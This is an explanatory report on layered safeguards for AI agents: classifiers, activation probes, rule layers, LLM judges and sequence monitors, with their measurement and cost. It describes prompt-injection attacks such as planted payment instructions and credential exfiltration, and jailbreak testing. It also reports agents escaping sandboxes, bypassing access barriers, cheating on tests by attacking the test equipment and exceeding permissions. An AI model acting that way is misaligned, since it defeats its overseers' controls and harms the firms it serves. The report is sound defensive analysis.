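# Layered safeguards for AI agents: what each level detects, what stacking costs, and how to evaluate the whole

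## AI agents, the harm they can do, and where a safeguard can stand

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, it can pay an invoice as well as answer questions about it. Companies now use agents for programming, web browsing and office work, but the access that makes agents useful also lets a mistake or an attack do damage outside the conversation. Developers therefore add safeguards, usually several at once, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. One safeguard may stop what another misses, provided the two do not fail on the same cases.

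Safeguards can be placed in the model, in the software around it, or outside the agent. What each can do depends on how the agent works and where the harm starts.

### How an agent works

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. Engineers also call this software the harness. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a memory, which stores knowledge and past actions, and divide the tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something. The tools connect the agent to its environment, which consists of the mailboxes, files, websites and payment systems it can reach.

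An office agent at a small firm might read staff email, edit files on a shared drive and make payments from the company account. When an employee asks it to pay this week's invoices, the software passes the request to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call to search the inbox, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then issues a call to open an attachment, compares the amount with a purchase order and issues a call to make the payment. The model keeps choosing the next step in this way until the job is done or it stops for help. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) treats this self-direction as what distinguishes an agent from a program that follows a fixed script.

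The model produces only text. The surrounding software turns that text into an action such as a payment, so a check can intervene before the action takes effect. Inputs are harder to check, because an employee's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, ranks whose instructions should prevail: the developer's, then the operator's (the business that deploys the agent), then the user's, and last the environment's. Chu argues that most agents in effect trust material from the environment far more than its rank warrants.

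### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early web-browsing agent, sorts risks by whether the user, the model or the website is "misaligned". Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses nearly the same division for its own agents.

The user may intend to cause harm. For example, an employee might tell the office agent to draw up false invoices and send the payments to his own account. He is authorized to give the agent work and does so through a normal channel, so only the content of the request is suspicious.

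A third party may plant an instruction in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's email could contain a hidden instruction to send the next payment to a different bank account. The employee who asked the agent to pay the invoices may never see it.

An agent may also overstep its task when nobody intends harm. In its reply to the NIST notice, Anthropic (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. In another example, an agent without access to the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Anthropic objects that NIST's existing guidance has no category for such failures, because it addresses attacks and deliberate misuse,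 and these cases involve neither.

Agents make ordinary errors often enough to measure. OpenAI ran the Operator model without mitigations on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks and counted 13 errors. The user could reverse eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. The sample is small and the model dates from early 2025. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but Anthropic reports that they are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by bypassing restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

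The three sources of harm can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a malicious prompt, and the agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The harm came from a third party, but the agent received the instruction as a user's request, so a safeguard that looks for departures from the user's wishes would have found nothing.

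### Three levels and two tests

Two questions place a safeguard: what can it see, in the sense of what information reaches it, and who runs it?

| Level | What it can see | Who usually runs it | Examples for the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The text going into and out of the model, and the model's internal activity | The model's provider | Training to refuse fraud; a classifier that scans prompts and replies |
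| Agent | The tool calls, permissions, files and credentials of one deployed agent | The firm that builds or deploys the agent | A payment limit; an approval step; a sandbox, which closes off files and networks |
| Ecosystem | Activity or records from many agents, accounts or organisations | A provider, platform, registry or industry body | A shared list of fraudulent payees; an identity that a bank can verify |

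A classifier on the provider's servers can read a payment instruction, but it cannot compare the bank details with the firm's ledger unless someone includes the ledger in the text it receives. A payment limit stops a large transfer whatever the motive, but it allows payment of a forged invoice for a small sum. If forty firms pay the same new account in one day, each payment may look ordinary to the firm that makes it, and only a party with records from several firms can spot the pattern.

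When the two tests disagree, the first takes priority, because a safeguard cannot detect what never reaches it, whoever owns it. Ownership determines who can repair it. Anthropic faced this problem with Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. It placed a check on outgoing requests inside the agent's virtual machine because, on its servers, Anthropic could not tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

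### Cases on the border

A provider's text classifier is separate from the model, but it counts as model-level because it reads only the model's text and the provider runs it. A similar classifier is agent-level if it runs in the firm's own software, where it reads each email before the model does and checks the sender against the address book. The "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is harder to place. It uses a classifier built on a language model to approve commands, and Anthropic lists it among its model defences. By the first test, it belongs at the agent level because it checks one deployed agent's actions before they run.

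Human approval can also be either a model-level or an agent-level safeguard. OpenAI trained Operator to request the user's approval before completing a purchase or sending an email, which is a model-level safeguard. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* instead recommends defining the approval triggers in code, so that the model's reasoning cannot bypass them. This is an agent-level safeguard, even though the user sees the same question on the screen.

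Labelling untrusted text requires safeguards at both the agent and model levels. The office agent's software records which words came from the employee and which from a stranger, so it can mark the stranger's words as data. The mark only helps if the model has learned to give marked text less authority. An evaluator should therefore test the agent-level labelling and the model-level training together.

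Suppose next that the firm runs thirty agents and sends all their tool calls through one gateway. If the gateway compares each call with the permissions of the agent that made it, it performs an agent-level check, though on a different machine. If it also detects that six agents have begun to pay the same unfamiliar account, it performs an ecosystem-level check, because no single agent has that information. One product can therefore supply both layers, but both fail if the gateway fails.

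A provider's monitoring across accounts is an ecosystem-level safeguard, even though it reads the same kind of text as the provider's classifier and is run by the same company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes users who break a harmful task into innocuous pieces and put them to a model in separate conversations. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time may find nothing to flag in any of them, while a monitor that joins the conversations at least has access to the evidence.

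### How published schemes divide the same ground

Bengio and colleagues also use three categories: techniques for developing safer models, monitoring and control during deployment, and tools for monitoring the ecosystem. The resemblance is partly misleading, because their first two categories separate building a model from running it. The second therefore includes content filters, monitors of a model's internal computation, human approval and sandboxes, although a provider runs some of these and a deploying firm runs others. Their ecosystem category mostly covers provenance, including watermarks and ways to identify models, along with early work on identifying agents.

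Microsoft describes four layers of safeguards. The model layer shapes how the agent reasons; the safety system layer filters and logs; the application layer sets permissions, workflows and escalation; and the positioning layer covers the information about the system that the interface shows users. Microsoft calls the application layer the decisive one because it is the only layer that builders fully control. That is a sound reason for builders to start there, but it doesn't show that the layer stops more harm, and Microsoft offers no measurements.

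Chu lists seven layers: foundation model, cognition (planning and reasoning), memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, ecosystem and governance. Chu also proves that a safeguard confined to one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another, because the safeguard's input is the same with or without the attack. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the attack leaves no trace in the data the safeguard reads. In the office agent, a stranger's email enters as the result of a tool call and then becomes part of the text the model reads, so a model-level classifier could detect an attack in it, though how often it does so has to be measured.

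The same safeguard can land in quite different places:

| Safeguard | Three-level scheme | Bengio and colleagues | Microsoft | Chu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Model | Safer models | Model | Foundation |
| Provider's content filter | Model | Monitoring and control | Safety system | Depends on what it reads |
| Limits on what the agent can reach | Agent | Monitoring and control | Application | Tool execution |
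| Agent identity that outsiders can check | Ecosystem | Ecosystem monitoring | Application | Coordination |

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) groups safeguards by function, such as preventing, detecting, containing or correcting an attack, rather than by place. *AgentWard* (2026) groups them by the stage of the agent's operation. Shared terms can also mislead. In *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), the "ecosystem" layer is the set of outside tools and services an agent connects to, which is as much a source of attacks as a place for defences.

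Three levels are enough to examine what a second layer adds, because the evidence available and the party likely to act on it both change from one level to the next. Planning, memory and tool execution are often parts of one firm's software, managed by one team. Separating them helps that team find a flaw, but it reveals little about whether another party's safeguard would have caught the case. Chu's scheme also leaves out human misuse of AI, one of the three harms at issue. The drawback of the coarser division is that "agent-level" covers both a fixed payment limit and a language model prompted for a judgment. These fail in different ways, so reported results should specify the kind of safeguard as well as its level.

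### Measuring a safeguard

Suppose the office agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and the firm adds one check on them. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Meaning | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all checked cases that are harmful | 10 of 10,000 actions, or 0.1% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful cases the check lets through | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases it flags or blocks | 50 of 9,990, or about 0.5% |
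| Attack success rate | Share of attempted attacks that reach their goal | 6 of 200 planted emails in a test, or 3% |
| Utility | Share of legitimate tasks completed correctly with safeguards on | 440 of 500 test tasks, or 88% (460, or 92%, without the check) |
| Overhead | Extra time, computation, money and human attention | Half a second per action, and 58 flags for a person to review |

The check raises 58 flags and is right about eight of them, or 14%. For base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is

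*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

If the base rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, about 62% of the same check's flags would be correct. A test set in which half the cases are harmful can make a check look far more precise than it will be in an office where almost everything is harmless. The invented rates used here are similar to those Anthropic reports for Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions.

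The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per task. At a rate of 0.5% per action, a task of 20 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Whether this lowers utility depends on what follows a flag, since a block may end the task, while a question to the employee may only delay it.

Attack success rate describes the whole system, unlike a miss rate, which describes one check. If the check misses a planted instruction but the model ignores it, the attack still fails. An attack success rate has to be reported with the number of attempts. On a public test of prompt injection, Anthropic reports a rate for its Claude Opus 4.7 model of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to earlier failures. The measure also excludes harm that involves no attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong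 emails by mistake.

Overhead is easiest to underestimate when it falls on people. At two minutes each, the 58 flags take a reviewer nearly two hours a month if the reviewer reads them all. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

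## What safeguards in the model detect

A model-level safeguard uses the text the model receives, the model's reply, or the computation in between. It can catch harm that is evident from the words, whoever wrote them, but not harm that depends on facts missing from the text, such as an employee's spending limit.

Providers train the model to respond safely, run separate classifiers on its input and output, and fit small probes to its internal activity. Many use more than one of these methods, so published results often describe a combination.

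### Training to refuse and to rank instructions

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it in how to behave. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In refusal training, a response to a harmful request scores well only if the model declines or gives only harmless help. Developers also need to score responses to innocent requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports safer answers and fewer needless refusals than with the company's GPT-5.6 models.

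Training in instruction priority addresses prompt injection. It aims to teach the model the order of authority that Chu describes, with the developer first and the environment last. OpenAI trains with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which plants a malicious instruction in material such as a web page. The model works on a legitimate task that requires reading the page, and the training rewards it for finishing the task without obeying the planted instruction. OpenAI also tests direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules.

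A trained model can use all the text it receives at each step. It can compare an instruction on the last page of a supplier's attachment with the employee's request, which a filter that receives only the attachment cannot do. Training affects the model whenever it generates output, so it can prevent the next tool call but cannot undo an earlier one.

Training raises no separate alarm. If the model ignores a planted instruction and pays the right account, the firm may never learn that someone attacked it. Training also doesn't give the firm a threshold to raise or lower, as a classifier does. OpenAI has added something similar to an adjustable threshold to Astra by training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, but the flag still has to come from outside the model.

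OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.99% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 99.79% of its indirect ones. The indirect figure was up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about 38 to 2 per 1,000. Because GPT-Red's approach also shaped the training, these scores may overstate how well the model resists unfamiliar kinds of attack. OpenAI also tested models on a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information, and revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. The older GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra still interacted with the board in 27%.

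All these tests use instructions, but some attacks contain none. Kim and colleagues separately classify "malicious data injection", in which the attacker supplies a false value, such as a financial parameter, and the agent uses it in a sensitive operation. A forged invoice with a new account number is one example. The employee asked the agent to pay the invoice, so the model has no conflicting instruction to reject. It can detect the change only if the supplier's old account number also appears in the text.

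### Classifiers on input and output

A classifier is a separate model that scores text for signs of harm and blocks or escalates text that scores above a threshold. Anthropic developed the best-documented design to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it has learned to refuse. The main worry is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful questions.

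*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. The developers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules defining permitted and forbidden categories of content. They used it to generate synthetic training examples, varied them to cover more forms of attack, and added large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appeared, they could change the constitution and generate new data.

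The system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier screened the input before the model answered and also checked for attempts to get around the output classifier. The output classifier scored the answer as the model produced it, so it could stop the answer partway through. People spent thousands of hours trying to break the system.

The output classifier examined a reply without the request that led to it. A list of ten company names and ten account numbers looks like ordinary bookkeeping on its own, but like preparation for fraud if the user asked for fictitious suppliers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores each reply together with the conversation around it.

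Reading the whole conversation costs more, so they also introduced a cascade. A light classifier screens all traffic and escalates only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the light check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the light check escalates a share *e*, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

To take invented figures, if the light check costs a hundredth as much as the expensive one and escalates 1.5% of exchanges, the cascade costs a fortieth as much as running the expensive check on everything. The drawback is that the expensive classifier never receives a harmful exchange that the light one has passed. If the light check has miss rate *m*₁, and the expensive one has miss rate *m*₂ on the harmful cases that reach it, the cascade's miss rate is

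*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂.

The light check therefore needs a low miss rate, but it can raise many false alarms if the expensive one clears most of them.

Perez and Sharma report that the full system, which also includes activation probes, uses one-fortieth of the compute of their exchange classifier before these improvements. This comparison does not show how much compute the system adds to an unguarded model. If the earlier classifier had used half as much compute as the model it guarded, the new system would add 1.25% to the model's compute.

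The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. If nearly all that traffic was harmless, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no method got the system to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This is good evidence against universal jailbreaks, but it does not give a miss rate, because a method that extracted five full answers would have counted as a failure, even though someone planning a crime might need only one.

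These classifiers also detect only the categories their training covers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research tasks, and another Claude model answers instead. A request for false invoices falls in neither category, so the office agent would have to rely on the model's own training to refuse it.

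In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are equally robust. If so, the change would help legitimate users, though a count of blocks does not show how many were mistaken.

The two products also illustrate a limit that more accurate classifiers would not remove. Penetration testing is lawful when the system's owner has agreed to it and usually a crime otherwise, but the request can be worded identically in both cases, so a classifier cannot verify consent from the request alone. Anthropic therefore gathers evidence from outside the conversation by vetting organisations before it gives them Mythos.

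### Activation probes

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its internal stages. An activation probe takes one such list and calculates a score from it. In a linear probe, the type that Perez and Sharma use, the score is

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added together. To build a probe, developers run harmful and harmless exchanges through the model, record the activations, and choose *w* and *b* so that the harmful exchanges score higher. The probe raises a flag when *s* exceeds a set threshold. The model itself does not change.

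Probes add little compute because they use activations the model already computes, whereas an external classifier has to process the text again with a second model. A probe can also run before the model writes a reply, because the activations exist once the model has read the input.

Perez and Sharma report that combining probes with external classifiers improved robustness and reduced cost. One plausible reason is that the two use different evidence. An attacker may disguise a request so that an external classifier labels it harmless, but the guarded model must still understand the request for the attack to work, and that understanding may leave traces in its activations. Probes may also become more useful if models' written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which leaves less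 evidence for a monitor that reads it.

A probe can detect only what the model represents internally. If the model mistakes a forged invoice for a real one, its activations may contain no sign of fraud. Even a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts well in a test may fail to block an actual attack. A probe also needs access to the model's activations. A firm that rents a model over the internet normally receives only text, so it depends on the provider to install a probe.

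### The model alone and with added safeguards

System cards sometimes give a model's attack success rate both with and without added safeguards. The rate without them shows how much protection the model's training provides, and the difference between the two shows how much the other layers add. Anthropic has published several such pairs for prompt injection, all from its own testing. The technology news site VentureBeat reported two of them from the company's system cards.

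| Model and task | How the rate counts attempts | Model alone | With safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser extension | Share of all attacks, with 100 attempts per test environment | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical screen | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Share of single attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% | VentureBeat |

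The rows come from different tests, so they are not evidence that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.5. The safeguards reduced successful attacks in every row, but by very different amounts. They prevented about 98% of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser, but only about a quarter of those on Opus 4.6 on a graphical screen, where the attacker had 200 attempts.

The setting affected the model's own resistance just as much. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts without added safeguards. On the graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached about 98% after 20, but it was only 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably fail nearly every time on some test cases and succeed quickly on others, so the success rate for one attempt is a poor basis for estimating the rate for many.

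The browser-extension test also included an older set of safeguards. Anthropic's attacker combined known techniques and adapted to the model's responses. The older safeguards reduced its success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8% without safeguards, 10.8% with the older set and 1.9% with the improved one. Sonnet was easier to attack than Opus when neither had safeguards, but Sonnet with the improved set was much harder to attack than Opus with none. A buyer choosing between those two agents by the model's own robustness would therefore have picked the one that was easier to attack. Anthropic gives a single figure for each set of safeguards, so readers cannot attribute the gain to any one classifier or check.

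OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. On 1,810 selected attacks, with up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled, so the improvement may reflect both training and the added layers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November.

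Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true share of scenarios with a successful attack could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

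In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This implies that OpenAI did not expect the models' training to be enough.

### Good judgment and missing facts

There is strong evidence that better-trained models overstep their limits less often. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

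OpenAI found a similar improvement when it tested how models respond to a barrier such as an "access denied" message, without the safeguards that might have stopped them from getting around it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after training Astra, so the model could not have learned the answers. In another test, the agent faced extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking the test equipment. Sol cheated this way in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

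Both companies acknowledge limits to these results. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not show that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated processes broader permissions than they needed.

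OpenAI ran tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user for approval.

| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
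| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Adding the policy to the instructions of Sol, the older model, reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as replacing it with Astra. Much of Sol's poor record therefore seems to reflect missing information about when to ask, although the policy may also have made the model more cautious in general. The policy did not reduce data leaks by Astra, which occurred in 4.3% of tests without it and 4.5% with it. Written guidance also helps against misuse. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions it receives on Anthropic's own website than with no safety instructions.

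Guidance can supply only the facts that its author knew. Suppose an employee asks the office agent to pay a supplier £4,000 on Monday and makes the same request on Tuesday. His limit is £5,000 on Monday, but before the second request the finance director lowers it to £1,000 in the payment system, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. The model receives identical text both times, so it computes the same activations and is equally likely to refuse. A classifier that reads only that text also gives both requests the same score.

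As in Chu's proof, identical inputs leave the safeguard with no power to detect the difference: across many such pairs, it will flag the same share of authorised and unauthorised payments. In terms of the miss rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *f*,

1 − *m* = *f*.

If authorised and unauthorised payments look identical to the model, a safeguard that stopped 80% of the unauthorised ones would also stop 80% of the authorised ones. More training could make the model block more or fewer payments, but could not help it distinguish authorised payments from unauthorised ones. It also could not distinguish between two employees with different authority who send the same request, unless the software supplied each employee's identity and permissions.

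The model also lacks information about other sessions, but a provider can supply some of it. OpenAI has tested Astra with a separate safeguard, which it calls safety context, that collects warning signs from several conversations. The model still depends on that system to select the right signs and deliver them in time.

The firm could write the employee's current payment limit into the agent's instructions. A well-trained model would probably respect it most of the time, but someone would have to update the instructions whenever the limit changed. Security engineers generally prefer to enforce such limits outside the model, where software can look up the employee's current limit in the payment system just before each payment.

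## Checks and limits built into the agent

The software around the model can protect the firm with checks, which judge whether a proposed action is harmful, and limits, which make some actions impossible regardless of intent. If the office agent proposes a £40,000 payment, a check might compare it with the invoice and block it as a mistake. A £5,000 limit on the agent's bank credential would stop the payment even if the employee wanted it and every check had approved it.

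A check has both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. A limit that works as designed misses nothing within its scope but gives no protection outside it. A rule is a limit only if the agent can't get around it. For example, a rule in the agent's software that rejects payments above £5,000 is a limit if every payment has to pass through that software. If the agent can also pay through the bank's website in a browser, the rule doesn't cover those payments.

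### One payment from request to bank

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, for £4,000. The agent runs in a sandbox that can reach only the firm's mailbox, shared drive and payment service. The model reads the invoice and outputs a payment call with an amount and an account number.

A rule layer compares the account number with a list of accounts the firm has paid before. If the account is new, the software escalates the call to a judge, a language model that reads the employee's request, the proposed payment and the relevant part of the invoice. A monitor then reads the payment together with the agent's earlier actions, and might flag it as the third payment to that supplier today. The software then asks the employee for approval. If the employee approves, it sends the payment to the payment service, which looks up the employee's current limit and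 rejects the payment if it exceeds that limit.

| Payment | What the checks can do | What the limits do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice for £4,000, after the finance director has cut the employee's limit to £1,000 | Nothing looks wrong | Refuse it |
| £40,000 entered by mistake for £4,000 | The judge can compare the two amounts | Refuse it |
| £900 to a stranger's account, because of an instruction in an email | The rule layer escalates the new account, and the judge may find the instruction | Allow it |
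| £900 to a stranger's account, because of a convincing forged invoice | The rule layer escalates the new account, but the judge finds no instruction | Allow it |

No safeguard in the model could detect the case in the first row, but the payment service only has to look up one number. In the last two rows, the amount is within the limit, so the outcome depends on the checks unless the firm also restricts which accounts the agent can pay.

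### Rule layers

A rule layer is quick and gives the same answer every time. Persuasive text has no effect on it because it does not interpret language, but someone has to express each rule as a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in permission controls. Those controls could enforce an estimated 16.6% of the rules according to an automated classifier, and considerably fewer according to human annotators' labels.

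A permission pattern can block a command or a file path, but it cannot inspect content, so it cannot enforce "never commit secrets". It also cannot enforce a rule that depends on meaning or on the state of a system. For the office agent, enforcing "never pay the same invoice twice" requires checking the ledger. A firm can write code to enforce such rules, but it has to write it separately for each rule.

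Lists of permitted values also can't separate legitimate tasks from attacks that use the same value. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Progent, an earlier system whose policies state which tools an agent may call and with what values. In one of the paper's test offices, some legitimate tasks involve emailing a colleague called Lily, and some attacks also try to send email to her. The policy must list her address for the legitimate tasks to work, but listing it lets the attacks through.

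Agent-Sentry, their own system, also records where each value came from. The source may be the user's prompt, a trusted tool such as the contacts list, or an untrusted one such as the inbox. Each proposed action then passes through up to three layers:

1. A statistical classifier examines the order of the tool calls and the origin of each value, and returns "allow", "block" or "ambiguous".
2. For ambiguous actions, the software consults a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. A listed value passes only if it also came from a trusted source.
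3. A judge decides the remaining cases.

In the attack that uses Lily's address, the address is on the list but came from an untrusted source. The action therefore goes to the judge, which finds that the user never asked the agent to email anyone.

The first layer settled 96.1% of decisions and the judge only 3.1%. The whole system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of malicious ones. When Sequeira and colleagues tested the system, without retraining, on the original tasks of two existing test suites, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs, partly because it flagged unfamiliar sequences of actions as suspicious. The design also relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. The software compares those reports with the source text, which reduces but doesn't remove this dependence.

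### Judges of single actions

A judge can handle cases that depend on what the user meant. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The account number is new and comes from an untrusted source, so the first two layers return "ambiguous" both for a genuine bill and for one where an attacker has added a line telling the agent to use another account. The judge reads an extract from the file and decides whether the number belongs to the bill or to an added instruction. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the judge would not reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

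They also ran the judge alone, with different models and instructions:

| Judge | Harmless runs allowed | Malicious runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, tuned instructions | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| 35 billion parameters, untuned instructions | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, untuned instructions | 70.5% | 81.6% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, so their count is a rough measure of its size. Sequeira and colleagues call the first column of results "utility", but it measures how many harmless runs the judge allowed, not how many tasks the agent completed correctly.

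With the untuned instructions, the smaller judge's apparent trade of usefulness for security depends on the banking agent, which supplied half of the attacks. The smaller judge blocked 87.2% of attacks on that agent, against 61.2% for the larger one, but did worse on each of the other six. Sequeira and colleagues describe their overall rates as simple averages across the seven test agents, but these block rates match averages weighted by the number of runs. If all seven agents count equally, the smaller judge blocked 74.0% of attacks and the larger one 84.3%. On the office agent, the smaller judge blocked 53.7% of attacks, against 96.8% for the larger one, and also stopped more legitimate work.

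The scoring also favours a judge that blocks indiscriminately. A malicious run counts as blocked if the judge stops it at the injected action or any earlier one, so a false alarm on a harmless step counts the same as detecting the attack. The smaller model also came from an older generation, so size was not the only difference between the models.

For the larger model, tuning the instructions mattered more than changing the model. Tuning raised the block rate by 20 percentage points and the share of harmless runs allowed by 16. The tuned judge alone did almost as well as the full three-layer system, so in this test the other two layers mainly reduced the number of calls to the judge. Sequeira and colleagues argue that a lone judge is brittle because attackers can manipulate it. That is plausible, but their results cannot settle it because they replayed recorded attacks that did not target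 the judge.

#### Permission and failed reviews

The office agent's judge also has to check whether an action is authorized. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping an operation fixed and changing only the evidence about permission. For example, a refund is allowed under an active delegation but forbidden once someone has revoked that delegation. Each scenario has two valid and two invalid sets of evidence, so a judge that always approved or always refused would get half of them wrong.

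Two of the eight judges made no errors on the 160 test cases, which shows that a capable judge can follow permissions when the software supplies them. Another judge, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, a model built to recognise unsafe content, allowed 72. A forbidden refund contains no unsafe content, so a content filter is unsuited to checking permissions.

The best judge was right on 99.1% of 1,215 further requests from published access-control examples. The reference answers came from policy engines, which are programs that apply formal permission rules, and those engines reproduced every answer. A firm that already has its permissions written as formal rules has little reason to use a language model to interpret them.

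Jing and colleagues also found that some blocks did not reflect the model's judgment. They asked one small model to return a detailed review of each operation, and the software blocked the operation whenever it could not read the reply. It blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable replies, and it allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced the model to use a fixed output format, the system still blocked every forbidden operation and allowed 71 of the permitted ones. A firm that counts only blocked actions could therefore fail to notice that its model is returning unreadable reviews.

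### Monitors of the whole sequence

Some harm can be detected only by looking at several actions together. Forwarding or deleting an email may be part of an agent's job, but Sequeira and colleagues point out that forwarding an email and then deleting it is unusual and may mean that an attacker is removing the evidence. Their first layer can detect this because it compares the order of the actions with the order in earlier legitimate runs.

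When an agent delegates part of its work to a sub-agent, a monitor needs the history from before the delegation. The sub-agent treats the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so if the main agent has misunderstood the user, the task still looks authorised to a monitor that reads only the sub-agent's work. Claude Code therefore checks the instruction when the main agent delegates it and reads the sub-agent's full history when the sub-agent finishes. The second check can come too late to prevent harm, and a flag at that point only adds a warning to the results.

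### Automatic approval in Claude Code

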